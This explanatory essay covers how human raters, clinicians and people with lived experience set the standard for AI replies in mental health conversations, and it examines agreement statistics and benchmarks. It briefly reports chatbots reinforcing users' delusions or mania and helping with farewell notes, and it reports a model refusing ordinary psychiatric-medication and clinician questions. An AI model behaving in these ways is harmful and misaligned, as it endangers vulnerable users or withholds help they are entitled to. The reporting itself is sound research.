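# Whose judgment should define correct AI behavior in sensitive domains

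## How human ratings become the standard for a correct answer

Companies that build AI models need some way to tell a good reply from a bad one. No program can check a reply to someone who is suicidal, hearing voices or refusing food the way it can check a sum or a piece of code, so developers ask people to judge these replies and treat their judgments as correct when training or testing a model. Labels and scores used this way are called *ground truth*, and the people who supply them are *raters*. Raters often disagree in a *sensitive domain*, a subject where a bad reply can seriously harm the user and where good practice is in dispute. Someone then has to decide whether to count the ratings of clinicians, people who have had the illness themselves, ordinary users or the public. Some researchers would keep everybody's ratings, including the disagreements.

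An invented case shows where the disagreement comes from. Late at night, a user writes that they have barely slept for weeks, that everyone would be fine without them, and that they won't call a hotline again because last time the police came to their door. One possible answer, the crisis reply, asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, gives a hotline number anyway, says that the reply was written by an AI program and not a professional, and urges the user to contact someone tonight. Another, the listening reply, gives no hotline number and begins by acknowledging the police visit and why it would put anyone off calling again. It then asks what the nights are like, whether the thoughts have ever turned into a plan, and whether there is one person the user could stand to tell.

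A rater who checks first for danger will probably prefer the crisis reply, because it gives a user at immediate risk somewhere to turn. A rater who cares most about whether the user keeps talking may well prefer the other reply, because the crisis reply offers the one thing this user has just refused. Clinical training does not remove this disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored AI replies. One looked first for possible harm, while another worried that a safe but cold reply makes people close the chat.

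### From one rating to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt, the user's message, which developers take from real conversations or write themselves. Jafari and colleagues wrote theirs, combining each of three levels of clinical severity with each of three degrees of directness, so some imaginary users state a risk outright and others only hint at it. They collected 360 replies from four AI models.

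Clinicians set the standard for a correct answer in the best-known medical tests. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, draws on 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a mental health test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

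People with *lived experience* have been through the condition or situation that the conversation is about. Research on online abuse has used such raters for some time. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists.

*Crowd raters* sign up online and need no training or lived experience. They are cheap and plentiful. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter had up to 25 crowd raters per item label the meanings of words in sentences, for less than half the cost of the conventional method, which uses trained annotators.

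A rater may work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Jafari and colleagues used one with eight factors, each on a five-point scale, including the severity of possible harm, active listening, empathy, and clarity about the limits of an AI model. The crisis reply would do well on that last factor and the listening reply on active listening, so the winner depends on how much weight each factor gets from whoever adds up the scores. Alternatively, the rater compares both replies, weighs their merits mentally, and picks the better one.

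The next step, *aggregation*, combines several ratings of the same reply into one label. The two usual rules are the majority vote and the mean. If three out of five raters choose the crisis reply, the majority label records it as the better one and omits the other two raters' disagreement. A soft label would keep the three-to-two split. If half the raters give the listening reply a 5 and the other half give it a 1, the mean is 3, even though no rater gave it that score.

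Developers put the resulting labels to several uses. One is to train a *reward model*, a model that scores replies and whose scores then steer the training of the AI model people actually talk to. In the common setup, the developer fits the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B equals

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If 60% of raters prefer the crisis reply, the fitted gap between the two scores is about 0.4. If 95% prefer it, the gap is about 2.9. But if the developer reduces the ratings to a majority vote before training, the narrow split and the near-consensus look identical in the data, and the fitting pushes both gaps as wide as it can. Some newer methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons have the same problem.

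Human labels also train *safety classifiers*, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which sort text into safe and unsafe, and they serve as the answer key in *benchmarks*, fixed tests on which developers compare models. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate.

For most benchmarks, bringing back human raters for every new model would be too expensive. HealthBench alone has 48,562 rubric criteria. Researchers therefore often have a language model, called an *automated judge*, apply the rubric, and check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used this method on 48,540 simulated conversations in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, and their judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3%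 of the cases the experts reviewed. Agreement can be lower on the criteria that matter most in sensitive domains. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four automated judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The judges scored replies too high overall. They were reliable on how informative a reply was, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety.

### Measuring agreement

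To decide whether to trust a set of ratings, researchers usually start by checking whether the raters agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. But percent agreement can be high by chance. Two raters who each mark 95% of replies as safe at random will still agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa (κ) takes the luck out:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

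Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if they labeled at random, each using "safe" and "unsafe" as often as they did in the real ratings. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 replies as safe or unsafe and agree on 90. They disagree on the other ten, with each rater calling five of them unsafe. Kappa then depends only on how the 90 agreed replies divide between safe and unsafe.

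| | Agreed replies evenly split | Agreed replies all safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters: safe | 45 | 90 |
| Both raters: unsafe | 45 | 0 |
| Only rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50 | 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The second kappa at least partly reflects a real difference in how the raters agreed. In the all-safe column, they flagged ten replies between them but never the same one, whereas in the evenly split column they flagged 55 and had 45 in common. A developer who wants to find the dangerous replies learns very little from "90% agreement" in the all-safe case, because that agreement concerns replies nobody flagged.

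A skewed dataset can also make good raters look poor. Passonneau and Carpenter calculate the same kappa of −0.05 for two raters who are each 90% accurate, on a task where 95% of items belong to one category. Their calculation is slightly off because it uses 90% agreement. If the raters err independently, they would agree on 82% of items, and kappa would be about 0.25. This still supports their point, because the same two raters would reach 0.64 on a dataset with equal numbers of each category.

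Safety data is now usually skewed, with far more acceptable replies than harmful ones. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models in over 50,000 simulated conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. If most replies are acceptable and the doubtful ones occur mainly where the right answer is unclear, a low kappa (little agreement between raters beyond chance) is hard to interpret. The raters may be unable to recognize harmful replies, or they may be competent but have had few to find. The full table of counts and a sample that deliberately includes plenty of bad replies both help to distinguish these explanations.

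A high kappa needs the same care in interpretation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report 83.3% agreement between their automated judge and the expert majority, with a kappa of 0.667. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of almost exactly one half, which is what a roughly even mix of pass and fail verdicts produces. If the judge and the experts had each passed nine cases in ten, the same 83.3% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.07.

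Krippendorff's alpha is also very common in this literature. It uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all the raters. It can also handle missing data and ordered scales, on which a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more is good, and researchers should not draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

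The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies; the rest comes from the raters. Jafari and colleagues use the common cut-offs, under which anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. Their version of the ICC treats a habitually strict rater and a habitually lenient one as disagreeing, even if both rank the replies in the same order. Skewed data also affects the ICC. If all the replies are about equally good, there is little real difference to detect, and the ICC drops however careful the raters are.

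Papers often report a second ICC, which measures the reliability of several raters' average rather than of a single rater's scores. If one rater's scores have an ICC of 0.30, the average of three raters has an ICC of 0.56 and the average of ten has 0.81. The dataset moves from "poor" to "excellent" even though the raters agree with each other no more than before. The higher figure estimates how closely the average from another ten raters of the same sort would match this one, but it doesn't show whether the average is a sensible standard.

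Agreement among raters does not guarantee accuracy, because raters who share a bias will make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two raters who always give the wrong answer on a yes-or-no task have a chance-corrected agreement of 100%.

How developers respond to low agreement depends on how they interpret it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Some saw low agreement as a fault to fix. One, who works on mental health, described using repeated training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labeling to bring clinical experts closer together. Others thought it showed that people hold different views of safety, and that the data should reflect those differences. Five interviews can't show how common either attitude is, but one widespread practice treats low agreement as a fault.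 Drawing on the review by Yu and colleagues, Li, Tang and colleagues note that 94% of the 210 benchmarks disclose uncertainty about their labels, and that developers often set a minimum level of agreement and drop the items that fall short. The crisis reply and the listening reply would be among the first items dropped, leaving a test made of easy cases.

### One true label, and raters who miss it

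Taking a mean or a majority vote makes sense if we assume that each reply has a correct label and that raters sometimes get it wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave that assumption a mathematical form that researchers still use. They studied medical records in which clinicians gave different answers about the same patient, and they wanted to estimate how often each clinician was wrong without knowing the true answers.

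The difficulty is circular. Anyone who knew the true answers could count each clinician's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the most probable true answers. Dawid and Skene start with a rough guess and go around the circle until it settles:

1. Guess each patient's true category from the share of clinicians who chose it.
2. Treat that guess as correct. Work out how common each category is and, for each clinician, how often they record each answer when the true category is, say, 2.
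3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each true category for each patient. An answer from a clinician who rarely errs in that direction now counts for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop moving.

This is an early use of the EM algorithm, which the two describe as "slow but sure". *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reanalyzes their example data, in which five anesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anesthetist graded the patients three times, several weeks apart. The model leaves the grade in real doubt for only a handful of patients. For one of them, it gives a 61% probability of grade 2 and 39% of grade 1.

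The method can overrule a majority, as a worked example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows. Put in terms of safety, suppose that 20% of replies are truly unsafe. Rater 1 flags 75% of unsafe replies but also 40% of safe ones. Rater 2 flags 65% of unsafe replies and 30% of safe ones, and rater 3, the best of them, flags 90% and 20%. Raters 1 and 2 now flag a reply and rater 3 passes it. A majority vote makes it unsafe. The model multiplies the probabilities:

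- unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The chance that the reply is unsafe is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. The two raters who flagged it raise false alarms too often to outweigh the third, who rated it safe and seldom misses an unsafe reply.

This is a real improvement on a majority vote, provided there is a true category to find. Pullin and colleagues offer to estimate the true class only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". A patient's fitness before surgery seems to meet that condition, but the two replies to the sleepless user don't clearly meet it. Suppose four raters pass any reply that points toward help, while a fifth fails every reply that does not remind the user they are talking to an AI model. The fifth rater has a clear standard and applies it consistently, but the statistical model will estimate a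 high error rate for her and discount her labels, as it would for a careless rater who happened to produce the same pattern. Somebody would have to ask her for her reasons to tell the two apart, because the ratings alone are not enough.

The same assumption has since carried over to automated judges. *AGORA* (2026) compares its own method of pooling scores from a panel of such judges with Dawid and Skene's. It measures quality on a continuous scale instead of in fixed categories, but still assumes that each item has a single true quality, which the judges estimate with varying accuracy.

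### Applying a rule or giving a view

Whether a dissenting label is an error depends in part on what the developer asked the rater to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* labeling, in which raters apply a written rule regardless of their own opinions, from *descriptive* labeling, in which raters are asked for those opinions. A prescriptive guideline might require any reply to a user who hints at suicide to include a crisis contact. The listening reply fails under that rule, and a rater who passes it has made a mistake. A descriptive question might be "Would this reply have helped you?", and a rater can hardly give a wrong answer to that.

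One experiment tested how much instructions affect raters' labels. Sixty raters, randomly split into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

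| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had to apply criteria but received only a brief definition. Its raters fell back on their own opinions and disagreed about as much as raters who had been asked for their opinions. Agreement rose only with guidelines detailed enough to settle particular cases. The study covered hate speech rather than mental health and used only 200 posts, but its result should make anyone wary of a rubric that just names a quality such as empathy and attaches a five-point scale.

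A project has to choose between a prescriptive and a descriptive scheme because the same disagreement among raters calls for opposite responses. Under a prescriptive scheme, it means that a rater misread the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer should fix whichever it is. Under a descriptive scheme, the disagreement may be what the project set out to find, and a majority vote would discard it. A dataset built without making this choice neither applies one rule consistently nor shows clearly what people believe. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets in their field were built this way.

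Descriptive and prescriptive annotation are both demanding. A descriptive dataset that claims to represent a population needs dozens or even hundreds of raters for each item. Röttger and colleagues cite one project that collected labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. Prescriptive guidelines take expertise to write and never cover every case, but outsiders can read them and object to them. The kappa of 0.78 shows only that the raters followed their guidelines, and it could have been just as high with bad guidelines. Someone must still decide what the guidelines say, and Röttger and colleagues warn that minority views can be lost at that point if marginalized people have no part in writing them.

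## The case for clinicians

Developers often have clinicians write such guidelines, usually because of their training. People in danger often don't say so outright. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models handle high-risk conversations, points out that risk may emerge slowly, through talk of hopelessness, isolation or growing substance use, and that dangers overlap. Someone who describes a violent partner may also be thinking about suicide. Clinicians learn to listen for these signs and ask follow-up questions. They also learn distinctions that most people never need. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested chatbots on simulated conversations with adolescents, uses criteria that separate suicidal thoughts from intent, preparation and an attempt, and all of these from self-injury without suicidal intent.

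Clinicians also know something about what happens to people after the conversation ends. The user in the earlier example has barely slept for weeks. The cause could be depression, the start of a manic episode, or a new baby, and the following month would look very different in each case. Any rater can judge whether a reply is kind, but a clinician who has followed many such patients can also judge whether it is likely to leave the person worse off. This probably matters most in psychosis, where a reply that agrees with a frightening belief may feel supportive but strengthen the belief.

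The other reasons are moral and legal. Clinicians owe their patients a duty of care that a licensing board or court can enforce, whereas crowd raters have no license to lose. This part of the case is weaker than it looks, because the duty is owed only to patients. A psychiatrist who scores 200 chatbot replies for a fee isn't treating the people who will later talk to the chatbot, and if one of her scores contributes to a death, it is hard to imagine anyone tracing it back to her. At most, she brings a professional habit of taking consequences seriously.

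A clinician's knowledge of outcomes is also indirect. She knows how her own patients fared, but has rarely seen how a particular chatbot reply affected the person who received it. Still, an informed guess about outcomes is better than an uninformed one, and this is the main argument for relying on clinicians.

### From a physician's judgment to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, awards points to models' replies based on physicians' judgments. The physicians come from 60 countries, and the conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model must write the best reply it can to the user's last message. Each conversation has its own physician-written rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*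 (2025). The average rubric has nearly ten criteria.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a rubric determines both what counts and how much. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria* for behavior that matters in many conversations, such as referring an emergency promptly. OpenAI applied these to a conversation only when several physicians agreed that they fit. An ordinary criterion may reflect one physician's view, and its point value does not show whether the whole profession would endorse it.

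The scoring itself needs no physician. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, takes one criterion at a time and returns a yes or a no. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, used the same rule to turn these verdicts into a score:

score = points for the criteria met / total positive points available

Suppose a physician wrote this four-line rubric for the user who won't call a hotline again.

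| Criterion | Points | Crisis reply | Listening reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicide | +10 | Yes | Unclear |
| Gives a way to reach human help tonight | +6 | Yes | No |
| Responds to the user's reason for not calling | +4 | No | Yes |
| Offers the hotline again without responding to that reason | −5 | Yes | No |

A "yes" in the last row subtracts points, because the judge records only whether the behavior occurred, not whether it was good. Prompts for automated judges state this explicitly. In the one printed in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a concise reply should get a "false" on the criterion "Is overly verbose". The crisis reply therefore earns 10 + 6 − 5 = 11 of 20 possible points, or 0.55.

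The listening reply's score depends on the first criterion. The reply asks whether the thoughts have ever turned into a plan, but it never names suicide. Under the same prompt, the judge can mark a criterion "true" only when a reply fully meets it. If the judge reads "directly" strictly, the listening reply gets 4 of 20 points, or 0.20, and loses badly. If the judge accepts a question about a plan as direct enough, the reply gets 14 of 20, or 0.70, and wins. The physician who wrote the criterion may never have considered this case, and GPT-4.1 decides how the criterion applies.

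To measure how much the choice of judge matters, Flathers and colleagues had judges from three companies score the same replies by 20 AI models. All three ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92 (1 means two rankings are identical). But the most lenient judge scored about 0.12 higher on average than the strictest, while the five best models were within 0.02 of each other. Scores from different judges therefore can't be used to compare the leading models. The similar rankings are reassuring, though they would also appear if all three judges misread the physicians in the same way.

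The same researchers found that HealthBench contains little mental health material. Three clinicians reviewed the likely candidates and, by majority vote, kept 610 of the 5,000 conversations. The largest group, 112 conversations, was about mental health around pregnancy and birth. Only 19 were mainly about suicide or self-harm. The public therefore learns very little from a good overall HealthBench score about how a model would answer the sleepless user.

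### Tests built for mental health

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench on September 23, 2026. It argued that most earlier mental health tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, which left a gap in knowledge about other mental health conversations, such as those about everyday stress or supporting a relative. Mock and colleagues list the test as having 1,215 items, 21% of them about teenagers, and classify its scenarios as not written by clinicians.

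DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a Chinese news brief, gives the same number of conversations and describes them as synthetic. It also reports that the clinicians come from 22 countries and that the test has 5,262 weighted criteria. A language model wrote the brief, so the country and criteria counts need some caution. If the criteria count is right, each conversation averages a little over four criteria, less than half the HealthBench average.

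*DistressBench* (2026), a set of crisis scenarios, shows in more detail how clinicians and a language model can share the work of writing a rubric. The model drafted the criteria, and licensed clinicians then edited them and weighted each from 1 to 20 by its importance in that scenario. The clinicians revised the drafts heavily, keeping only 531 of 4,613 criteria word for word and adding 1,731 of their own. The model influenced the rubrics through the seven fixed dimensions in its instructions, which the clinicians kept to.

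CounselBench had professionals grade replies directly, without a rubric for each conversation. According to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, the researchers took 100 real questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous users. They collected 400 answers from three language models and from therapists, and 100 mental health professionals completed 2,000 evaluations, five per answer. This method costs far more per reply than an automated judge and is expensive to repeat for each new model, but the professionals could object to problems that no rubric had anticipated.

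### Clinicians inside a developer's process

OpenAI has used clinicians to decide what its models should learn, as well as for benchmarks that test models after training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, some rated or analyzed replies from different models, and others advised on the general approach.

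The company keeps detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe good and bad replies in each kind of sensitive conversation. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no outside force can do this. It then offers breathing and grounding exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. A rater who cared only about warmth might have preferred a reply that didn't challenge the belief.

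Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to check the result. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI also ran automated tests, which measure whether replies comply with its taxonomies.

| Area | Clinicians: drop in undesired replies, GPT-4o to updated GPT-5 | Automated test: compliant replies, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 |
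|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated results look much better. In the first row, noncompliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% drop, compared with the 39% drop the clinicians found. The two columns use different starting models and different conversations, so they shouldn't be expected to match. There is also reason to trust the clinicians' figures more. OpenAI used the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automated test partly measures how well the model learned the guide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also says that the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, so an old model will look especially bad on them.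 The improvement the clinicians found is smaller but still large, and they could dislike a reply even if it followed the guide.

### Known effects and informed guesses

These other tests could use the distinction Transluce made in its August 2026 evaluation between *clinically validated* and *exploratory* behaviors. Transluce scored 14 behaviors, which it defined with a working group of over 30 clinical experts from organizations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line. Half are clinically validated, which means that their effect on people in crisis is well understood. The exploratory half are less clear-cut behaviors that Transluce came across during the evaluation, such as helping with creative writing when the details suggest that the story is about the user's own suicide.

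A clinician's authority depends on whether a behavior's effect is known. When it is, the clinician is reporting evidence, and a layperson who disagrees is probably wrong. On the short story about suicide, the clinician has only an informed opinion. Refusing might protect the user, or it might take away one of the few ways they have of talking about suicide. A HealthBench rubric can give ten points to either kind of criterion, and the final score doesn't show how much of it rests on evidence.

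Some of Transluce's results would hold up under almost any standard. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%. Few people would defend the older models' responses. The remaining problems tend to occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task, such as helping someone write farewell notes to their family. Many of these cases fall in the exploratory half, where a panel's opinion is hardest to check.

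### How a panel settles on one answer

Clinicians start out disagreeing, but a developer can get a single standard from them in several ways. In a *calibration session*, everyone scores the same few replies separately, then compares scores and argues about the differences, often rewording a criterion as a result. Mock and colleagues began with what their clinicians thought a chatbot should and should not do in 72 scenarios, and reduced this to 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring. Another group of clinicians might have ended up with different criteria.

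*Adjudication* keeps the first ratings and has someone settle conflicts afterward. For K-Bench, six clinicians, including some trainees, rated 151 conversations, and each conversation received at least three ratings. The most common answer became the consensus. The principal investigator and a research associate then reviewed the transcripts to settle ties and discrepancies. The method is quick and leaves no gaps in the data, but two people decide what counts as the clinicians' view on the contested items.

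In a *Delphi process*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts separately and anonymously rate a list of statements, such as "A safe reply asks directly about suicide." An organizer sends back the spread of ratings along with people's reasons, and everyone rates again. Statements that pass a threshold of agreement after a few rounds go into the standard. Anonymity prevents the most senior expert from swaying the others by rank, but people can still drift toward the middle once they have seen the group's ratings.

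Developers use the clinicians' consensus, however it was produced, to check the automated judge. K-Bench's judge matched the consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues take this to mean that the judge reproduced the standard more consistently than the clinicians agreed with each other. But the comparison favors the judge, because individual mistakes affect a consensus less. A clinician would also match the consensus more often than she matches one colleague, particularly if her own vote helped to form it. A fairer test would compare both the judge and each clinician with the consensus of the remaining clinicians.

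Some of the agreement was also easy to get. The judge matched the consensus every time on items about basic clinical judgment, where the 125 model setups on K-Bench's leaderboard average 99.8 out of 100, but it matched 77.5% of the time on the severity of a user's suicide risk.

### Objections

Clinical standards developed around long relationships between people. A therapist can see the patient's face, remember earlier sessions, call a relative, or book another appointment. A chatbot has only text and may never hear from the user again. Advice that works as one step in a course of treatment may be useless or harmful as a single reply. This objection applies especially to HealthBench, because it grades only the answer to the last message.

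Newer tests partly answer this objection. K-Bench, SAFE-Teen and the suicide-risk test VERA-MH all simulate conversations of up to 20 exchanges, which can reveal failures that don't show up in a single reply. When a simulated teenager in SAFE-Teen pushed back against a chatbot's limit, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this happened with more than 80% of the chatbots. Some clinicians also have experience much closer to a chatbot's position. People who work on crisis text lines write to strangers they can't see, often only once, and Crisis Text Line was part of Transluce's working group. A developer could answer much of the objection by choosing more clinicians with that background.

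Critics also suspect that clinicians are too cautious. A clinician can face a lawsuit when a patient dies, but hardly ever when a patient feels brushed off and stops talking. After a career under that pressure, she may habitually favor replies that include a hotline number, even when she faces no legal risk from the reply she is rating.

The rubrics don't reward blanket caution, though it is reasonable to suspect that they would. In the HealthBench subset that Flathers and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 refused to respond in 10 of the 610 conversations, mainly to questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. Those refusals scored near or below zero. K-Bench's clinicians wanted models to explore a risk by asking about it, and models did worst on this, averaging 79.9 out of 100. A chatbot that gives a phone number and stops asking would lose points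 there. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues similarly complained about replies that were safe but cold.

Clinical judgment is less settled on when a reply must mention a hotline or a referral. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a clinician-led effort to write rules for mental health chatbots. Its two raters agreed less on crisis resources (a kappa of 0.59) and on the minimum standard for referral (0.50) than on limits around medication (0.88), though the referral and medication figures rest on few contrasting cases. The project also set aside 500 prompts from a benchmark of needless refusals to check the effect of a revision to its rules. That seems a better way to address overcaution than guessing at the raters' motives.

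A harder objection is that the developer picks and pays the panel. More than 100 people answered Mock and colleagues' advertisement for clinicians. The researchers interviewed 19 and chose seven after a paid trial, and five more clinicians came from earlier collaborations. These are sensible ways to hire, but they let the people hiring decide who counts as an expert. The order of work matters too, because in OpenAI's five-step process the company maps the possible harms and starts measuring them before outside experts review its definitions. A clinician who thinks the company is worried about the wrong harms can object only after that work has begun.

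None of this shows that paid clinicians adjust their scores to please a client. Their fees would worry outsiders less if everyone could read the rubrics and ratings, but how much gets published varies widely. OpenAI published HealthBench, which allowed Flathers and colleagues to critique it in detail, but it uses the evaluations from its October 2025 work internally. Transluce relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for privileged access to their models, and it published a template of the agreements it signed with them, along with its transcripts and rubrics. K-Bench, some of whose authors work at the company Kivira Health, publishes its methods and results. It withholds its test prompts and scoring examples so that developers can't train on them, which means outsiders have to take much of the evaluation on trust.

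An automated judge makes all of these objections more serious, because it applies the panel's standard far more often than the panel could. At Transluce, more than a million automated verdicts are based on the judgment of 30-odd experts. Defenders can fairly reply that fatigue doesn't affect an automated judge and that researchers can spot-check its verdicts. But human raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while an automated judge is likely to repeat the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up.

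Checking the judge against the panel can't reveal what the panel missed. Jackman (2026), in *When psychiatry does not learn*, argues that professional authority in psychiatry can shape which harms people measure and whose testimony they believe. If nobody on the panel thinks about what happens when a call to a hotline brings the police to the door, the rubric will have no criterion for it. A reply that ignores the user's fear of calling again will then lose no points for that in any of the million verdicts.

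## The case for people with lived experience

Someone who has called a hotline and then opened the door to the police could have told that panel what its rubric lacked. The usual reason for wanting raters with lived experience is that they know about harms other people overlook. Advocates often add two moral arguments. Some say that doubting people's accounts of their own lives without good reason wrongs them, and others say that people who will live with a decision are owed a part in making it. A developer who only wants knowledge can interview a few patients, add the missing criterion and go back to using clinicians, but that isn't enough if patients are owed a say.

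### Noticing harms that others miss

The claim about knowledge draws on standpoint theory, which Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminist scholars developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that what people can easily know depends on their social position, and that people with little power sometimes understand an institution better than those who run it. For example, a psychiatric patient has to learn what the staff expect in order to go home, but the staff can do their jobs without learning what the ward is like at night. Most standpoint theorists add that people have to reach this understanding by thinking about what happened to them, usually with others in the same position, so by that reasoning a diagnosis alone doesn't make someone a good rater.

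Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared insiders with trained outsiders. Two pairs of raters labeled 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from the online network of a teenage gang member in Chicago. The insiders were a community member and an outreach worker, whom a local violence prevention organization chose for their knowledge of the area and its gangs. The outsiders were social work students, who trained for the task and spent a week observing Twitter accounts from the dataset. The researchers gave the insiders no definitions of the three labels because they wanted to learn how the insiders defined them.

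In interviews, the local experts explained what they had seen in the images. One recognized a handmade card as the kind people make in prison, which influenced a decision to label the photo "loss". Both recognized the faces in a drawing as well-known local rappers who had all been killed. They could also tell a hand sign that claims membership in a gang from one that insults the gang.

The local experts' advantage was uneven, though. On aggression, the two students' labels had a correlation of only 0.23 (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation), compared with 0.54 for the experts. On loss, the students agreed with each other more than the experts did, 0.82 compared with 0.66, and the two pairs' merged labels correlated at 0.84. The students could evidently recognize most expressions of loss without having lived in the neighborhood, but aggression was much harder for them. With two raters in each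 group, individual habits could explain some of these differences, and the experts admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) made a larger comparison in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate social media comments for toxicity and for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. Each person rated up to ten comments on ten-point scales, from a set of 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones. The researchers gave the same task to several AI models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash.

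| Average score | Ableism: ableist comments | Ableism: harmless comments | Toxicity: ableist comments | Toxicity: harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 7.15 | 2.23 | 7.07 | 2.55 |
| Non-disabled raters | 6.19 | 2.25 | 6.01 | 2.44 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 | 6.50 | 2.53 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 | 5.32 | 1.92 |

Disabled people scored the ableist comments higher than non-disabled people did, but not the harmless ones. This suggests that they were recognizing ableism rather than taking offense more readily. Claude was oversensitive in general, rating both kinds of comment as more ableist than disabled people did. For example, it gave 6.6 for ableism to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters gave the comment 1.33 because its writer was objecting to the slur.

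But the test favors the disabled raters. The researchers found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained about them, so the disabled raters were partly agreeing with other disabled people. The harmless comments were also easy to judge, because some had nothing to do with disability and others described the writer's own experience of it. A harder test would include clumsy but innocent questions from strangers, where it is more difficult to tell whether a rater's objection comes from knowledge or sensitivity. The non-disabled raters also recognized the problem, giving the ableist comments an average of 6.19, about one point lower than the disabled raters did.

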